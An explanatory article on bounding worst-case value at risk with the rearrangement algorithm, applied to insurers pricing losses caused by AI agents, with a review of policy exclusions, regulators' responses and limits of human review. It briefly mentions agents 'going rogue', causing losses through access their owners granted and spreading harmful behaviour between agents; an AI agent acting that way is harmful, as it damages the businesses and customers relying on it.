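*Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) presents the rearrangement algorithm, a numerical method for bounding the value at risk of a total when only the marginal distributions are known. The algorithm improves on one that Puccetti and Rüschendorf published in 2012.

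Suppose an insurer sells cyber, professional liability and general liability policies, all of which might have to pay for mistakes by AI agents. For each kind of policy, the value at risk rises by $10 million with each percentage point, from $10 million at the 95% level to $50 million at 99%, and losses never exceed $60 million. The worst 5% of years for each kind therefore divide into five equally likely ranges of loss, from $10–20 million up to $50–60 million. The insurer doesn't know which of these ranges occur together across the three kinds of policy.

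If the slices match in order, the total loss is at least $30 million in 5% of years, which is the sum of the three separate values at risk. The next table matches them differently, with losses in millions of dollars.

| Cyber | Professional liability | General liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 90 |

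Every column has the same five losses as before, but the total is now at least $90 million in 5% of years, so the worst value at risk is at least three times the sum of the individual values at risk. This worst case occurs when the totals in the bad years are as equal as possible, because any excess in one year could have raised the smallest total instead.

The algorithm takes one column at a time and reorders it so that its largest loss goes with the smallest total of the other columns, its second largest with the second smallest, and so on. In the table, the rows of the first two columns add up to 40, 70, 50, 80 and 60, so the third column's loss of 50 goes beside the 40 and its loss of 10 beside the 80. The algorithm repeats this across the columns until the smallest row total stops rising.

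These figures use the lower end of each slice. Using the upper ends gives $120 million, so the worst value at risk is between $90 million and $120 million, and thinner slices would narrow this range towards $105 million. Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2015), in *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk*, also give a quick upper bound:

VaR_α(L₁ + … + L_d) ≤ d × the largest VaR_{1−(1−α)/d}(Lⱼ).

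If the total of three losses exceeds 3x, at least one of them must exceed x. So if each exceeds x at most 1.67% of the time, the total exceeds 3x at most 5% of the time. For the three kinds of policy, x is about $43 million, so their total exceeds $130 million at most 5% of the time.

This small table has 14,400 possible arrangements, few enough to try them all, but ten kinds of policy with 20 slices each would have about 10¹⁶⁵. The algorithm is fast but may stop too early. If all three columns start in ascending order, it reverses the first, and the other two then already satisfy its rule, so it can stop with a smallest total of only $70 million. Analysts shuffle the columns first to make this less likely, but Hofert and colleagues point out that convergence is not guaranteed.

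### How useful the worst case is

Di Lascio, Giammusso and Puccetti call the algorithm's upper bound too large for practical use and say the scenario behind it seems unrealistic. In the table, the most expensive year for cyber policies coincides with the mildest of the bad years for professional liability, whereas a fault in a widely used model would probably make both expensive. If all the worst slices coincided, the value at risk would be lower, but the insurer would lose at least $150 million in 1% of years.

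Expected shortfall avoids this problem. It is $105 million with either arrangement, the sum of the three separate expected shortfalls, because the worst 5% of years are the same for every kind of policy. Embrechts and Wang find that for portfolios of many risks, unknown dependence generally leaves value at risk more uncertain than expected shortfall. An insurer that knows its marginal distributions but not their dependence has good reason to use expected shortfall.

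More information narrows the bounds. Di Lascio and colleagues note that data on pairs of losses can reduce the worst-case value at risk. *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) attributes another approach to Bernard and Vanduffel, in which the analyst uses a fitted model for the outcomes where they trust it and allows any dependence elsewhere. For example, an insurer could use its model for ordinary years, when it has plenty of claims to check the model against, and assume the worst-case dependence for years when a major provider fails.

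All these methods need the marginal distributions, and insurers covering AI systems have little data on those either. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) reports that the lack of past claims makes losses from agents hard to price.

### How insurers and authorities have responded

Many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI, which insurers call silent coverage. According to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked American state regulators for permission to exclude these losses, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands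 of claims at once.

Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three versions. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies, another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), many traditional policies still cover AI losses.

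Cyber insurers have moved more slowly. Reuters reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording, partly because an agent can cause a loss without any hacker, using access that its owner gave it. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a December article by the law firm Stewarts, says that few cyber policies had adopted AI exclusions that would deny cover to the victim of an attack by an agent. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

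Trout and colleagues say that insurers who do offer AI cover control accumulation by excluding large failures at model providers and limiting each policy to tens of millions of dollars. A limit on each policy does little to reduce the number of claims, so 400 policies with limits of $20 million each could still cost $8 billion. Excluding provider failures protects the insurer but leaves the loss with its customers, who would still all suffer it at once.

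Public authorities have so far done less than the paper recommends. A committee of the British parliament has called for scenarios of AI-related financial shocks. Trout and colleagues want the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, and the governing council of the Lloyd's insurance market to commission such scenarios, with loss estimates. They also suggest that the US Federal Insurance Office, which asks insurers to model a terrorist attack each year, choose one that involves AI. The paper's lead author works for a company that sets a standard for AI agents and would benefit from a larger insurance market, but insurers from several other companies contributed to the paper.

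### Whether varied uses and human checks keep losses separate

Some features of the market should keep one fault from causing losses everywhere. A model that misreads dates may cost a shop money on refunds but do no harm to a company that uses it to draft advertisements. Trout and colleagues add that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, that most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and that developers fix flaws quickly.

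These are good reasons to expect fewer claims than there are companies using a model, but weaker reasons to treat the claims as independent. A backup helps during an outage, but models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, and a backup won't take over if nobody notices the error. Trout and colleagues also warn that today's backup arrangements mainly manage load for individual companies and do little to contain harmful behaviour that spreads between agents.

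Human checks can greatly reduce these losses. In the example of 1,000 insured companies, if people stopped nine tenths of the losses from the provider's fault, the fault would cause 40 claims instead of 400, and the 99% expected shortfall would fall from about $210 million to $33 million. But this assumes that reviewers work as well during the fault as on an ordinary day. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, reviewers have a fixed capacity and check a smaller share of actions when many need attention at once. If a company's reviewers can check 50 refunds a day and a faulty update produces 500 bad ones, at least 450 will go out unchecked.
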